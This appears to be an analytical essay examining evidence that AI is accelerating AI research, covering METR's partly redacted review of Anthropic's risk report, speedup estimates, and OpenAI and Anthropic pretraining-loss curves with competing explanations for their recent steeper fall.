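Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the removed material included most of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

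Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also discloses that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

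Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than its private one. In August, its public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher factor plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

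The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors around the start of November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 15, though it agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in this assessment or see the unredacted version.

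### From faster progress back to labor

Cotra also works backward from the doubled pace to how much AI must be speeding up researchers. The argument starts from

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency

Suppose training compute and compute efficiency each used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three triplings in a year instead of one, or three times the previous pace. If compute had been growing more slowly than efficiency, the required factor would be between two and three, which is the range Cotra uses.

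Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, and compute stays on its previous trend, the speed of research rises with the square root of labor (the σ = 1 case in Whitfill and Wu's formula). Making efficiency improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the speedup of about 12× that Anthropic staff now informally report from internal models.

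If Claude did make researchers four times as productive in March, then by the same arithmetic efficiency would have improved twice as fast as before. With compute and efficiency contributing equally, overall progress would have been only 1.5 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate, in the Opus 5.5 system card in late September, was at least 1.5×.

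The agreement between 10× and 12× is only weak evidence for either number. Cotra's number depends on the assumption that compute and labor matter equally, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish from the data. The staff's number has the weaknesses METR found in the earlier survey. If extra labor were a poor substitute for experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's case of σ = 0.5, no amount of it would more than double research effort. A doubled pace of progress would then need some other cause.

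### One jump or a steeper slope

A single large model can make progress look faster for a while. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one year a bigger model adds another 10 at once. Scores rise by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the old pace, and by 15 again the next. Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, could have produced such a jump in early 2026.

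We can test this by looking at the models that came after the jump. If nothing else changed, their scores should rise at the same rate as before, but from a higher level. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone are consistent with this, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7×, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to METR's 1.9×.

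In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) takes a middle position. dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump on its own, but redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterward is also 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's trend since October 2025 rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. With the jump taken out, the new rate would be about 25, which is still a clear acceleration. However, there are few models to fit, and a line with both a jump and a change of slope can fit a handful of points fairly easily.

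Another rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. A comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, compares the two companies. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate of improvement increased by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company's rate has therefore doubled once, and the frontier as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as it did in early 2024.

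Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI help with research, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's doubling, a year later, might have had the same cause. This would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4× for all developers combined, since some of them would already have sped up before October 2025. It also fits METR's view that other factors contributed at the start.

However, METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot check them. I expect that a late start in reinforcement learning explains some of Anthropic's extra pace in 2025, and that it will explain less with each later model. Another year of scores should make this easier to judge.

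### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect everything a company does to a model, but OpenAI's data cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to use this measure as a shared basis for safety standards, and thought that goal justified showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

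The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

It is the same quantity as the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, these losses mean typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

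Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), with Tom Cunningham as a third contributor. The analysis covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. It fits two straight lines to the losses, and the lines meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterward by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast.

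The factor of seven is uncertain because only part of one year comes after the break. METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Any acceleration is surprising if the recipe stays the same. On a scaling curve like Microsoft AI's, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. A company whose compute grows at a steady rate should therefore see its loss level off gradually. To make the loss fall faster, the company has to add compute at an increasing rate, find a better recipe, or both.

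The measurement could also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an average over tokens can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may look smaller than it was, making the earlier line too flat. This couldn't produce the drop in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

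### Explanations for the faster fall

Three things could have made OpenAI's loss fall faster, and they don't exclude each other.

OpenAI's models may have caused the 2026 drop by finding better optimizers, data or model designs for their successors. This is the explanation that would matter for compounding, and the timing fits, because coding agents had become much more capable by early 2026. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI systems had already caused most of the drop this way, he would probably have said so.

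OpenAI may have returned to much larger pretraining runs after using its extra compute elsewhere for a time. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but that finding doesn't apply to OpenAI.

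**Delayed human research.** Researchers may have kept finding improvements throughout those years that OpenAI could not use in a large run until later, so the improvements reached the models together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers this the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years before that. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used spare compute for a few larger runs.

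The graph can't show whether research sped up. Suppose human researchers find enough improvements each year to lower the loss by 0.05, but the company can't use any of them until the third year. The loss would stay flat for two years and then fall by 0.15 in the third. A fitted line would show a sharp acceleration that year, although the researchers worked at the same pace throughout.

OpenAI's real numbers look somewhat like this. The loss fell by about 0.15 in the three and a half years between GPT-4, in March 2023, and the model at 0.76. That averages 0.04 a year, about twice the rate before 2026 and a quarter of the rate since. So the break in February 2026 probably exaggerates how much the underlying research has sped up. The research may still have sped up, because the average could hide a real increase at the end of the period.

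The three explanations predict different things for 2027. If the gains came from a stock of delayed research, the loss should fall more slowly once that stock runs out. If they came from more compute, further gains are limited by how fast OpenAI can get chips. If AI systems are finding the improvements, and finding more as they get better, the loss could keep falling quickly for longer than under the other two explanations.

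### Anthropic's loss curve and the missing break

Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own pretraining loss on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki. METR added the data to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies use different test data, so their curves aren't comparable point by point.

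This comparison partly supports gw's account of OpenAI. Anthropic hadn't stalled, so it had no backlog to catch up on, and its curve bends less sharply. But two years of delayed research at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's curve bends at all.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index has a break at the same time as the one in OpenAI's loss. If OpenAI's base models had suddenly begun to improve several times as fast, its benchmark scores should presumably have started to rise faster too.

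Reinforcement learning explains part of the mismatch. Kaplan writes that when Anthropic scaled it up, capability scores rose a great deal but the loss hardly changed. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a more specific answer on December 5, Techkoll reports. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, meaning how much more they can solve when they write more before answering. The capability indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher because its base is better or because it uses tokens better. OpenAI's models relied on these two sources in different proportions at different times. If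 their gains came mainly from better use of tokens until 2025 and mainly from better base models in 2026, the loss would have a sharp break while the capability scores rose steadily.

METR offers this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. If one source of progress sped up as the other slowed down, OpenAI's models improved at much the same overall pace as before, which would make the loss weaker evidence of a takeoff.

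Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, give a rough idea of how much progress the loss doesn't capture. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. The newer ones still scored higher, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35–75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than a lower loss, though Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models.

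### Data that could isolate the training pipeline

Anthropic's labor figures cover everything its engineers and researchers do, so they can't isolate changes to the training pipeline. Capability scores can't either, because they also depend on how much a model writes during a test. Pretraining loss is the most useful published measure because nothing after pretraining affects it, but it covers only that stage and has to be combined with the compute each model used.

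As an invented example, suppose the old recipe follows the curve L = 0.4 × C^(−0.1) + 0.5, where L is the loss and C is compute relative to the last model trained with that recipe. That model has a loss of 0.90, and a new model reaches 0.80. The old recipe would have needed C = (0.4 ÷ 0.3)^10 ≈ 18 to match it. If the developer used 18 times the compute for the new model, the recipe hasn't improved. If it used four times the compute, the new recipe is about 4.4 times as efficient.

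This method still misses faster kernels. C counts operations, and a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, so its benefit appears as additional compute. Measuring that benefit would also require each run's chip-hours and utilization. A gain as small as the tiling rule's would be undetectable anyway. On the invented curve, 1% more compute lowers the loss by 0.0004, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell each day in 2026.

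Readers could use compute and chip-hour figures to tell better recipes from bigger runs, but not to tell AI's contributions from people's. To measure AI's contribution, a developer would have to record who or what proposed each change, then train models with and without the changes that AI systems found. The developer could estimate the effect by training small models of several sizes both ways, at a fraction of the cost of a frontier run, though the gain might not hold at full scale. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison.

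METR has seen some of the necessary data. Anthropic gave METR measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and estimates of algorithmic progress, then redacted much of this from the public report. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In June 2026, Anthropic had also limited the use of Claude for other developers' frontier training work. The company evidently thinks both its methods and Claude's help with training would be valuable to a competitor.
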